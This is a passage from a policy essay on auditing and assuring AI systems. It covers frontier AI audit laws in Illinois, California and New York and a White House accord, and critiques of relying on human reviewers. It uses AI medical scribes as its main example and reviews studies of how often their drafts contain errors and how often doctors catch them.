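| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit of large developers | Law; audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later |
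| California's SB 53 | No audit; large developers describe their use of outside assessors | Law; in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No audit; large developers describe their use of outside assessors | Law; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies hire an external auditor | Voluntary; by 31 December 2026 |

Lawyers describe the scope of the Illinois audit differently. DLA Piper (2026), which quotes the law, says the auditor checks compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they manage catastrophic risks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor checks compliance with the Act's obligations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the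 auditors examine "model risks and mitigations".

An auditor can check whether a developer did what the law and its own framework require without examining whether the model is dangerous. DLA Piper's reading, which stays closest to the text, suggests that Illinois mostly requires this kind of compliance audit, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

The law sets minimum requirements for the framework. Under Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, it must cover how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and whether the measures against them work. It must also cover how the developer reviews those assessments before deploying a model. Outside evaluators may therefore test the model while the auditor checks whether the developer considered their findings. The public gets a summary of the assessments and their results, and Morrison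 Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that developers must state how far third-party evaluators were involved.

Developers have more freedom in California and New York than in Illinois. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls the audit the Illinois law's most significant departure from the other two states' laws. In California and New York, a developer might satisfy the disclosure duty by describing a very modest role for outside assessors. Readers can criticise that choice, but no independent auditor has to confirm that the description is accurate.

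The White House Accord is quicker but much less definite. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

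Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed to hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards to audit against. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

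Even the auditor's task is a little unclear. The Accord calls for an assessment of whether the controls work, but the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to an auditor hired "to monitor model safety". Monitoring is ongoing work, and a company may come to treat an auditor hired to do it as part of its own safety team.

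### How much an auditor can see

An outside auditor is more independent than an internal one but often sees less, a trade-off Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Developers have reasons to limit what outsiders see, including trade secrets, security and embarrassment. Duball reports that after the companies signed the Accord, Trump told reporters it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they were so complex. Complexity is a good reason to choose a capable auditor, but it doesn't justify giving that auditor less access.

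According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Illinois requires a developer to give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published in redacted form. Developers and auditors will probably disagree about what is "reasonably necessary".

Tying the level of access to the claim being checked would make those disagreements easier to settle. An assessor checking a scribe's error rate needs to run recordings through the exact version that hospitals use. Checking whether doctors catch errors requires the hospital's logs and permission to plant mistakes. Checking how the vendor responds to faults requires every fault report, including the ones the help desk closed. None of these checks requires the model's internal numbers, but an assessor might need those, or at least the developer's own test results, to find out why a new version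 guesses at garbled words.

A developer that refuses an assessor access should lose any claim that depended on that access. The lowest grade in the Carnegie Mellon report works roughly like this, because it means the assessor couldn't evaluate the system. Cockburn goes further, suggesting that regulators could treat missing evidence as grounds for a presumption against the operator or supplier. This would give companies a reason to keep good records, but a small clinic might be penalized for lacking evidence that only its vendor could have saved.

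### Who pays and who qualifies

Companies usually hire their own auditors, so they can choose a lenient firm and agree on a narrow scope. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that issues a favourable report on safety controls it helped to design. Desai objects that the Accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

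Desai's remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, published methods and independent review of the auditor's own work. Where appropriate, accreditation would also check an assessor's competence and impartiality. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule requiring it. But Kim and colleagues, who sell no such product, also think auditors should have standardised training and accreditation. Illinois law has detailed requirements for auditors' competence and conflict-of-interest screening, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

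These measures reduce conflicts of interest but don't remove the largest one, since an accredited auditor still wants the client to hire it again next year. A stronger arrangement would have vendors pay for the audit without choosing the auditor. Supply Ontario, for example, could charge every scribe vendor a fee and appoint the assessor itself, so that no vendor could reward a favorable report with more work. This costs less per product when many vendors sell similar systems. It would be harder to arrange for six frontier developers with very different models, and a government that appointed the auditors could also put pressure on them.

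Desai warns that smaller firms may be unable to afford assurance, and many scribe vendors could be in that position. Assessors could apply much lighter checks to a product that only formats dictated text than to one that suggests diagnoses.

### Auditing without settled standards

Financial auditors can compare a company's accounts with detailed rules, but few such standards exist for AI. Skadden reports that an AI auditor in Illinois must nonetheless follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of AI audits that found the available standards minimal at best, and a later study that found growing agreement around the EU's AI Act and NIST's framework, both of which remain broad. Kim and colleagues drew their own baseline from earlier tools and their team's experience, which is a reasonable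 start but doesn't reflect a consensus in the field.

Supporters can reply that standards tend to grow out of practice, so auditors have to start before standards exist. An assurance case helps in the meantime. If the practice claims that no more than 3 signed notes in 10,000 name the wrong drug, an assessor can test that claim without a general standard for scribes. But organisations may choose claims they can easily meet. The Accord has a similar problem. Mascellino reports that its signatories will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety, so their auditors may end up checking them against rules the companies wrote together.

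Some providers have started to combine old and new methods. Desai describes a joint offering by AICPA (the US accountants' association) and AIUC (which certifies AI agents) that adds technical tests of agents to SOC 2, an established examination of a service company's controls. The tests are repeated every quarter, whereas the Illinois audit is yearly. Unless the certificate names the model version and lapses when that version changes, a vendor could still change its model nine days after a test and show customers the old certificate for almost three months.

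### When a good report misleads

A tidy diagram can make a weak argument look strong. Whoever writes an assurance case usually wants to use or sell the system, and may look harder for supporting evidence than for reasons the argument could be wrong. Desai warns that readers can also mistake a limited finding for a general endorsement when major risks fall outside an assessment's scope.

For this reason, someone other than the author should look for flaws in the case, and should get credit for finding them. The practice can publish these flaws and their fixes, so that readers know the signatures once counted as evidence and no longer do. It can also list on the first page what the case doesn't cover. For the scribe, that would be omissions, interpreters and referral letters.

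Exclusions matter just as much in an audit of the company that trained the scribe's language model. The developer's Illinois audit concerns how it manages catastrophic risks, so the developer could pass even if its model confused hydralazine with hydroxyzine every week. If a vendor advertised that the developer had passed, a doctor might reasonably, but mistakenly, take this as a sign that the notes are reliable.

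## The case that oversight and audit can legitimise unsafe systems

A developer's audit may be entirely accurate, but a doctor would be wrong to treat it as proof that an AI scribe's notes are reliable. Sceptics argue more broadly that the promise of human review or an outside audit can persuade regulators, buyers and patients to accept a system they would otherwise have rejected. If the system then fails, they argue, the reviewer takes the blame while the organisations that built and bought it keep using it.

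This argument doesn't require reviewers to be useless. Suppose doctors at a hospital type the wrong drug in 5 notes out of 10,000, and an AI scribe would draft 20 wrong ones. The hospital assumes that doctors will catch 90% of these, leaving 2, so it buys the scribe. In practice they catch half, leaving 10. The review prevents 10 errors, but patients are still worse off than before, because the hospital would never have bought the scribe without its faith in the review. (These figures are invented.)

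The promise of human oversight is persuasive because people want that oversight. The foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports that patients, carers and the wider public consistently stressed its importance.

### Green's case against relying on the reviewer

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies on government decision-making algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by an algorithm, and an agency can comply by having an official approve every output, however quickly. Another 14 emphasise officials' discretion to overrule the algorithm, which helps only if they can tell when it is wrong. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human input. This rules out obvious rubber-stamping, but an official who takes the review seriously can still misjudge the output.

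Green concludes from the research that people can't do the job these policies give them. They follow bad advice from algorithms and override good advice, and explanations don't reliably help them tell the two apart. Their working conditions add to the problem. Commenting on Google's spam protection, Green observed that "the human overseers are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

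Agencies often adopt algorithms because they consider officials inconsistent or biased, yet they rely on those officials to notice the same faults in the algorithm.

Green's second criticism is that if the reviewer can't do the job, a policy that relies on review makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable without fixing it. In the Loomis case, Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult a commercial risk score at sentencing, partly because they remained free to disregard it. The judge's discretion made it easier to accept a score whose workings the defendant could not examine. Green also discusses a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false match by face recognition software. When officers have to confirm a match, a police force can blame such an arrest on poor detective work and keep the software.

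Green would instead require the agency to complete two stages before it adopts an algorithm. It must first justify using an algorithm for that decision at all, and give empirical evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. It must then submit this justification to democratic public review, and can't proceed without approval.

For an AI scribe, the first stage would begin with the benefits. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) quotes the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, as saying that there is some understanding of the minutes saved but "very little understanding of the outcomes", meaning what those minutes make possible. A health service would then have to show how many planted errors doctors catch in ordinary clinics. The second stage would suit a national buyer better than a family practice, which could not realistically hold a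 public hearing on its software.

Green wrote about government algorithms such as risk scores, and the argument applies only partly to generated text. A judge can't check at sentencing whether a defendant will reoffend, but a doctor can compare an AI scribe's draft note with a conversation that ended a minute ago. Asking doctors to review these notes is therefore more reasonable than asking judges to review risk scores, though this doesn't show that doctors do it well.

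### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to people who take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without those readings, so the aircraft switched to a mode that gave the pilots control and removed the usual stall protection. One pilot wrongly pulled the nose up. Another tried to take over, but neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

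The warnings then became misleading. The nose rose so steeply that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly began to lower the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

French investigators blamed a combination of causes, including the system's feedback and the crew's responses and training. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on this type of aircraft, but this plane still had the old ones.

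Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control, and no certificate covers how the two work together. When the handover goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed. A company that sells AI scribes could argue similarly. If its instructions tell doctors to check every draft, it can say that it told them to expect errors such as a wrong drug, and that the doctor is at fault if one remains in the signed note.

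The idea has limits. Elish examines how people perceived blame for a few famous accidents, mostly in the United States, and doesn't analyse legal liability. Elish also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall, and describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, but months of inquiries had found a software error by the time the public heard about the accidents. This suggests that good records and an unhurried investigation can protect an operator, so a doctor has a personal interest in the clinic keeping the recording and the original draft.

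### Scribes outside Britain's medical device rules

A recent decision in Britain shows how much can depend on a reviewer. In July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, its guidance on which AI scribes are medical devices. Whether a product is a device depends on its intended purpose, which the manufacturer defines in its labelling, instructions and promotional material. Software intended to diagnose, monitor or treat disease is a device. Documenting a consultation is administrative work, even if the document is later useful to a doctor. The MHRA compares this with software that reproduces a medical text digitally, which a doctor may use in making a diagnosis but which doesn't itself diagnose.

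MHRA gives five examples of products that are not medical devices. They transcribe a consultation, summarise it, arrange the information into lists such as current medications, suggest clinical codes for conditions mentioned, or draft letters and discharge summaries. A scribe that suggests diagnoses is a device. A scribe that only writes summaries is also a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis", even though an identical product without that claim is not.

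Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, said in National Health Executive's *MHRA and NHS England clarify rules for AI clinical scribes* that the guidance would remove ambiguity and speed up the adoption of lower-risk tools that save clinicians administrative work. The guidance explains existing law and creates no new exemption.

Formally, the doctor's review is not the reason these scribes fall outside regulation, yet a clinician reviews the output in all five examples. The only product in the guidance without this review also orders tests by itself, which would make it a device anyway. MHRA doesn't say how it would classify a scribe that saved a plain summary to the record without anyone checking it. Going by intended purpose alone, that scribe might also be administrative, but this is hard to reconcile with the emphasis on review in every example.

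NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter that MHRA's chief executive also signed, states that users remain responsible for "reviewing, validating and approving" anything an AI scribe generates before they rely on it for a patient's care. The Royal College of Physicians objects that responsibility for errors will now fall more heavily on clinicians and hospital trusts. It also disputes that summarising is merely administrative, because the software selects what was important enough to include. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates complain that the ruling relies on doctors to judge products they have not been trained to assess.

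Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes errors that can get past a reviewer. One test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a particular kind of nerve damage. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient heard that they had the condition. Another scribe recorded an instruction to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. The patient watchdog Healthwatch England collected these cases and found that it was often patients who noticed the errors. The cases don't give an error rate, and notes that doctors corrected in time go unreported.

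The MHRA ranks warnings as the lowest level of risk reduction and tells manufacturers to reduce risks by design first. A reminder to check every note is very close to a warning. But the guidance doesn't address how to handle products that aren't medical devices, even though their manufacturers have the most reason to rely on such reminders.

Critics can exaggerate what patients have lost, however. When the NHS announced a registry of scribe suppliers in October 2025, it required them to hold Class I device status, the lowest class. The MHRA requires outside certification only for higher classes. Class I products can fail in the same way. Fortune (2025) reported that a false diagnosis from a low-risk AI tool entered a British patient's record even though the rules required a clinician to review the output first. The practice appeared not to have dealt properly with the errors beforehand. Device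 status does bring extra surveillance after a product goes on sale, as the law firm Mills & Reeve points out in *AVT* (2026). A manufacturer that has to look for faults may find those that individual doctors miss.

AI scribes in England still need the two safety cases that the health service's standards require. The joint letter adds that boards should consider automation bias, monitor risks and obtain contractual rights to address poor performance, including when the AI model changes. It sets no minimum review time or share of errors that reviewers must catch. A board could therefore follow all the advice without learning whether its doctors notice when a scribe records the wrong drug.

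Vendors have an interest in presenting the problem as a lack of training. Tim Cooper, a GP and clinical director at the scribe company Heidi, argues in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically, not regulation. Such training may well help, but it also makes doctors responsible for weaknesses that only the company can fix.

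An AI scribe's main selling point is that it saves doctors time, but its main safeguard, the doctor's check of its output, takes up some of that time. If the scribe saves two minutes of typing and a careful check takes one, a hospital can't use both minutes for extra appointments and still claim that its doctors check carefully. The hospital shouldn't count the same minute in both its business case and its safety case.

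England's health safety investigators may clarify some of this. In August 2026 they opened an inquiry into how scribes may contribute to harm in hospitals and how people understand accountability for their safety. They expect to report in summer 2027.

### Harms that happen before anyone uses the system

Assurance can also mislead when its scope is too narrow. An assessor can establish that a scribe rarely harms patients without asking how its developers made it. The model may depend on data labellers in low-income countries who do distressing work for little pay, on books and personal information that the developer took without permission, and on chips made with raw materials from dangerous or polluting mines. Training and running the model also use electricity. None of this shows up in a test of drug names, so a product could be labelled "responsible AI" while most of the harm it causes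 falls on people far from the clinic.

These problems don't seem unique to AI, since laptops and search engines have similar supply chains, but that seems a weak excuse for leaving them out of AI assurance. Other industries already use human rights impact assessments, environmental reporting and certified suppliers, and AI buyers could adapt these methods. A family practice can't inspect a mine or a labelling centre, but it can ask the vendor what checks exist, and a large public buyer can make the answers a condition of sale.

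Adding every harm to one assessment would create another problem, because a good score on energy use could hide a bad one on patient safety. Reporting separate findings with clearly stated limits would be more honest than giving one overall grade.

### Faults that compound along the chain

Even an assessment confined to patient safety can miss a fault if it examines each component separately. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses the term "cascade" for the way components influence one another along a supply chain.

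One example is a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's software classifies the combined material as a mental health crisis. This triggers an intervention plan, a language model writes a response suited to a crisis, and the employer receives a formal report about ordinary stress. Each component may have handled its input reasonably.

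A scribe could fail similarly, as these invented figures show. Its speech recogniser can't make out 1 drug name in 100, but it passes its safety test because it marks every one of those names as unclear. The language model also passes its test, where the transcripts are clean and it gets only 1 name in 10,000 wrong. When the two are connected, the model replaces the unclear names with plausible guesses, half of which are wrong. The scribe then writes the wrong drug for about 1 name in 200, about 50 times the model's error rate in its test.

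Testing the complete scribe on recordings would reveal this error rate, but not its cause. Neumann and Singh make the same distinction. An auditor who treats the whole application as a black box can see what goes wrong without learning which interaction caused it or who should fix it. Access to the language model's internals helps only partly, since other companies' filters, instructions and databases may remain hidden. Agents are even harder to audit because they can choose their tools while they work, so the chain an auditor examined may differ from the one that runs the next day.

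Neumann and Singh make a conceptual argument and don't measure how often cascades cause harm. They want audits of the whole chain in addition to tests of models. Their criticism is therefore a reason to distrust a collection of separate certificates, but not to give up auditing.

### What defenders reply

Supporters of human oversight can accept most of Green's evidence and still blame poor design. Green's proposal allows for this reply, because an agency that redesigns its oversight can pass the first stage by showing that the new version works. But the agency can't adopt the algorithm first and promise to improve the oversight later.

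Removing the reviewer could increase errors. In the hospital example, doctors reduce the number of wrong drugs from 20 to 10, so ending their review would double the errors. Green doesn't recommend simply removing human oversight either. The sceptics' argument is mainly about whether to adopt or keep a system, and even a weak check is usually better than none while a flawed system remains in use.

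Under Green's alternative, an agency that has to prove its oversight effective is in effect writing an assurance case, which is open to some of the same abuses. The agency could plant errors that are easy to spot, or test its most attentive reviewers when their workload is light. Public approval could then give a poor system more legitimacy than a private audit would. Ontario's list of approved scribes shows how official endorsement can go further than the evidence supports. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) describes the products as "recommended by the provincial government", although the province's own tests had found the errors.

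Despite their different language, sceptics and careful defenders of human oversight both reject the idea that a reviewer's presence proves a system safe or excuses deploying a defective one. Both could also accept that safety calculations should count the reviewers' catch rate as zero until somebody has measured it in working conditions. Under that rule, the hospital would have compared 20 wrong drugs with 5 and decided not to deploy the scribe.

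Sceptics and defenders of oversight still disagree about what to do while the evidence is missing. A strict sceptic would keep an AI scribe out of clinics until its sponsor has proved the oversight effective. A defender might allow a small trial in which a second person checks every note against the recording, because some evidence can come only from real clinics. The trial would cost far more per note than ordinary use, and a vendor or hospital unwilling to pay for it could not deploy the scribe.

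## Whether reviewers catch the errors in generated text

A hospital that agreed to pay for a trial of its AI scribe would have to decide what to count. People often confuse three quantities: how often drafts are wrong, how often reviewers notice, and how often an error that nobody noticed harms a patient. If a hospital produces N notes, the expected number of patients harmed is roughly

N × e × (1 − c) × h

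where e is the share of drafts with a serious error, c is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and h is the share of missed errors that do harm.

In a hypothetical example, 5% of 10,000 drafts contain a serious error, doctors catch 60% of the errors, and one in 50 missed errors hurts a patient. Four patients are hurt. If doctors caught nothing, ten would be hurt, but the scribe's error rate would still be 5%. The share of missed errors that cause harm can also change with the other two rates. Doctors may catch the most dangerous errors first because these stand out, leaving milder ones, or they may miss dangerous errors that read smoothly.

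Researchers have often counted the errors in scribes' drafts but have seldom measured how many of those errors doctors catch. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training junior doctors to use scribes, observes that relying on review assumes both that doctors are competent reviewers and that they do the review. Published evidence "speaks to neither", because most studies of scribes in use have measured the time doctors save and how burdened they feel.

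### How often drafts are wrong

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. No real patients took part. The consultations comprised 57 recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 simulated American outpatient visits and 40 consultations written by the team. Two of the products received replayed audio, while the third worked from transcripts and produced two versions of each note.

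An AI model searched every note, flagged 13,678 possible mistakes, and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two AI judges from different companies then compared each of these with the transcript and tried to refute it, and a third model decided when they disagreed. This left 618 findings in 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified failure. Some findings describe the same mistake, so there could be as few as 265 distinct errors.

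One scribe replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine. Two scribes described physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed this might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Other failures would probably be rarer in a real clinic. For example, the scribes often invented a patient's name or sex, but a product connected to the patient's record would already have those details. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a failure to 24.8%.

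Two clinicians checked samples without knowing what the AI judges had decided. A doctor on the research team upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. The samples also included 13 possible errors that the judges had rejected, and the clinicians considered all 13 genuine. The judges may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which from these samples.

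They also tested how much the count depends on the standard by having the stricter judge's model review the proposed errors in 115 of the notes again, with instructions to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of notes with a verified failure rose from 28% to 97%. Even with the strict instructions, the other company's model, working alone, found failures in 55%. None of these figures is the true error rate, because there is no agreed standard for what counts as an error in a note.

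The definition of an error also affects a reviewer's measured catch rate. A doctor who corrects every wrong drug but leaves clumsy headings alone would have a high catch rate if only serious errors count, and a low one if clumsy headings count too. A hospital therefore has to define serious errors before it can measure what share of them its doctors catch.

Fox gives an address at Composo, an AI evaluation company, which could benefit if buyers conclude that scribes need more evaluation. The team used none of Composo's commercial products in the study and published its prompts and findings, so others can repeat the count. The more important limitation is that no clinician reviewed the drafts as they would before signing them. The study shows the errors reviewers would have to catch, but Fox and colleagues write that "sign-off is not measured".

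They also had no notes written by clinicians for comparison. Researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration made that comparison, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). They gave recordings of five standardised visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing which were AI-generated. The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases. But a scribe's output is meant to be a draft, so a fairer test would compare the clinicians' notes with AI drafts that a doctor had corrected.

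### What doctors noticed at Davis

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a pilot that the University of California, Davis ran in its clinics in July and August 2024. Thirty-one doctors volunteered and used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. They assessed 356 of the drafts, rating each error from 0 to 5 by the risk it would pose if nobody corrected it.

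The doctors considered 337 of the 356 drafts free of significant error. The other 19, or 5.3%, contained an error rated 4 or 5. One draft wrongly said that the patient had diabetes, and another told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which wasn't part of the plan. Omissions were the most common problem, affecting 64 drafts, while 41 contained something the scribe had made up.

This is much lower than one note in three, but the two studies counted different things. At Davis, doctors had to notice an error before they could report it, so the 5.3% is closer to e × c than to e. If they noticed only half of the serious errors, the real rate in the drafts would have been nearly 11%. They assessed their own notes, typically about four hours after the visit. They were early adopters, who may have been more forgiving of the scribe or more careful than their colleagues. The pilot also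 used a scribe from 2024, so its error rate may not apply to current products.

The vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes, of which doctors left 143 (14.9%) unchanged. In the median note, they changed 9% of the words. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another.

The lack of edits to 143 notes doesn't show that nobody read them. Doctors found no problems in 242 of the 356 drafts they assessed, so a careful reader could have left many drafts unchanged. Doctors also edit for reasons unrelated to safety. The ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34% of the words, yet gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they assessed. There were only three of these specialists, so the heavy editing may just reflect how they like their notes to look.

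An edit doesn't prove that the doctor checked the whole note either, since a doctor can rewrite the plan without looking at the list of drugs. The size of an edit is also a poor measure of its importance, because replacing "hydroxyzine" with "hydralazine" changes only one word. Taylor suggests monitoring how many notes doctors leave unedited or edit heavily, which could reveal a change in their vigilance. If one doctor's share of unedited notes doubled in a month, the clinic would have a reason to investigate. To find out whether the doctor was reading the drafts, it would still need to know how long they were open or whether the doctor caught planted errors.

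### Why omissions are harder to spot

Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two commercial scribes on scripts made from 11 real outpatient visits. Medical residents read the doctor's part aloud while a researcher played the patient, and the residents then looked for errors in the scribes' drafts. They found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 drafts, and 88 were omissions.

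Biro suggests that omissions may be the hardest errors to find, because a doctor can recognise an added symptom or a wrong drug on the screen but has to recall a missing detail. Recall gets harder if the doctor has seen several more patients before opening the draft.

The limited direct evidence fits this explanation. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the Fox study, cites an experiment in which doctors reviewed text without seeing its source. They caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions researchers had planted. Doctors did better in other studies, but on easier tasks. A doctor who was in the consultation has an advantage over these reviewers, at least while the memory is fresh.

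A low catch rate for omissions considerably lowers the overall rate. If 69% of errors are omissions, as in Biro's test, and a doctor catches 30% of those and 90% of everything else, the doctor catches about 49% of all errors (0.69 × 0.3 + 0.31 × 0.9). A clinic that planted only wrong drug names to test its doctors would measure a 90% catch rate and greatly overestimate how well they review notes.

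It is unclear how common omissions are. They made up 23% of the verified findings in Fox and colleagues' audit, compared with 54% to 86% of the errors in the other audits they considered. Their AI judges rejected most of the proposed omissions, often because the missing detail seemed unimportant or appeared elsewhere in the note.

Official guidance often expects doctors to catch omissions anyway. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of guidance on scribes, quotes an Australian document that tells clinicians to confirm that a note is "true, accurate, and complete".

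### Doctors given faulty advice

In several experiments, researchers have planted errors in an AI system's medical advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which were error-free for half of the doctors and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other half.

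The doctors offered error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered advice containing errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice could be larger.

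The trial doesn't measure how often doctors caught the errors, however. Doctors in the faulty-advice group faced three bad recommendations and also lost the benefit of three good ones. Some may have spotted an error but been unable to work out the right diagnosis alone. A third group without any AI advice would have shown how much of the difference came from doctors being misled.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring detection because every doctor answered each question twice. The 46 participants, from 21 countries, all worked in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned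 23 right ones.

In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor was initially right and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these, or 65%. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The citations may not have caused all of this difference, because they weren't randomly assigned. A persuasive wrong answer could have made doctors both trust the sources and change their minds.

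Results are more encouraging in image analysis. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings. Pathologists lost accuracy by adopting the AI's error in only 12 of those cases. They can examine the tissue for themselves, which may help them resist a bad suggestion. But some pathologists could have been wrong in the other 108 cases without the AI's influence, so we can't conclude that they caught 90% of its errors.

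A doctor who checks a note just after hearing the consultation has an easier task than the doctors in the advice experiments, who had to solve difficult cases. But the doctors in Pakistan knew that someone was studying their answers and had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, while few doctors spend that long checking a note.

### Knowing about a fault but not correcting it

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied a different kind of oversight. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people. The job applicants had earlier done arithmetic, and the loan applicants had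 decided how much borrowed money to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to decide without AI, 474 to see recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to see recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. They told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate. Both AIs were statistical prediction models rather than generative AI.

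The warning did not protect applicants. Professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women, those who used the fair AI favoured neither gender, and those who used the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Yet the professionals often overruled the AI. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. In the terms of the earlier signal-detection example, these overseers had a low threshold for overruling the AI but little ability to tell which recommendations they should overrule. A manager who saw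 how often they disagreed with the AI might have wrongly concluded that the oversight was working.

The payment scheme is one reason for caution, because most participants would have earned more by always following either AI and could have lost money by correcting its discrimination. Real employers may create a similar conflict, though. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends moving from individual oversight to an integrated system with technical measures, training and continuous monitoring of outcomes.

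This experiment is less informative about whether doctors catch wrong drugs, which they can recognise in a single note. Discrimination usually becomes visible only across many decisions, so a professional looking at one pair of applicants may have no way to recognise it.

### Whether warnings, training and forced checks help

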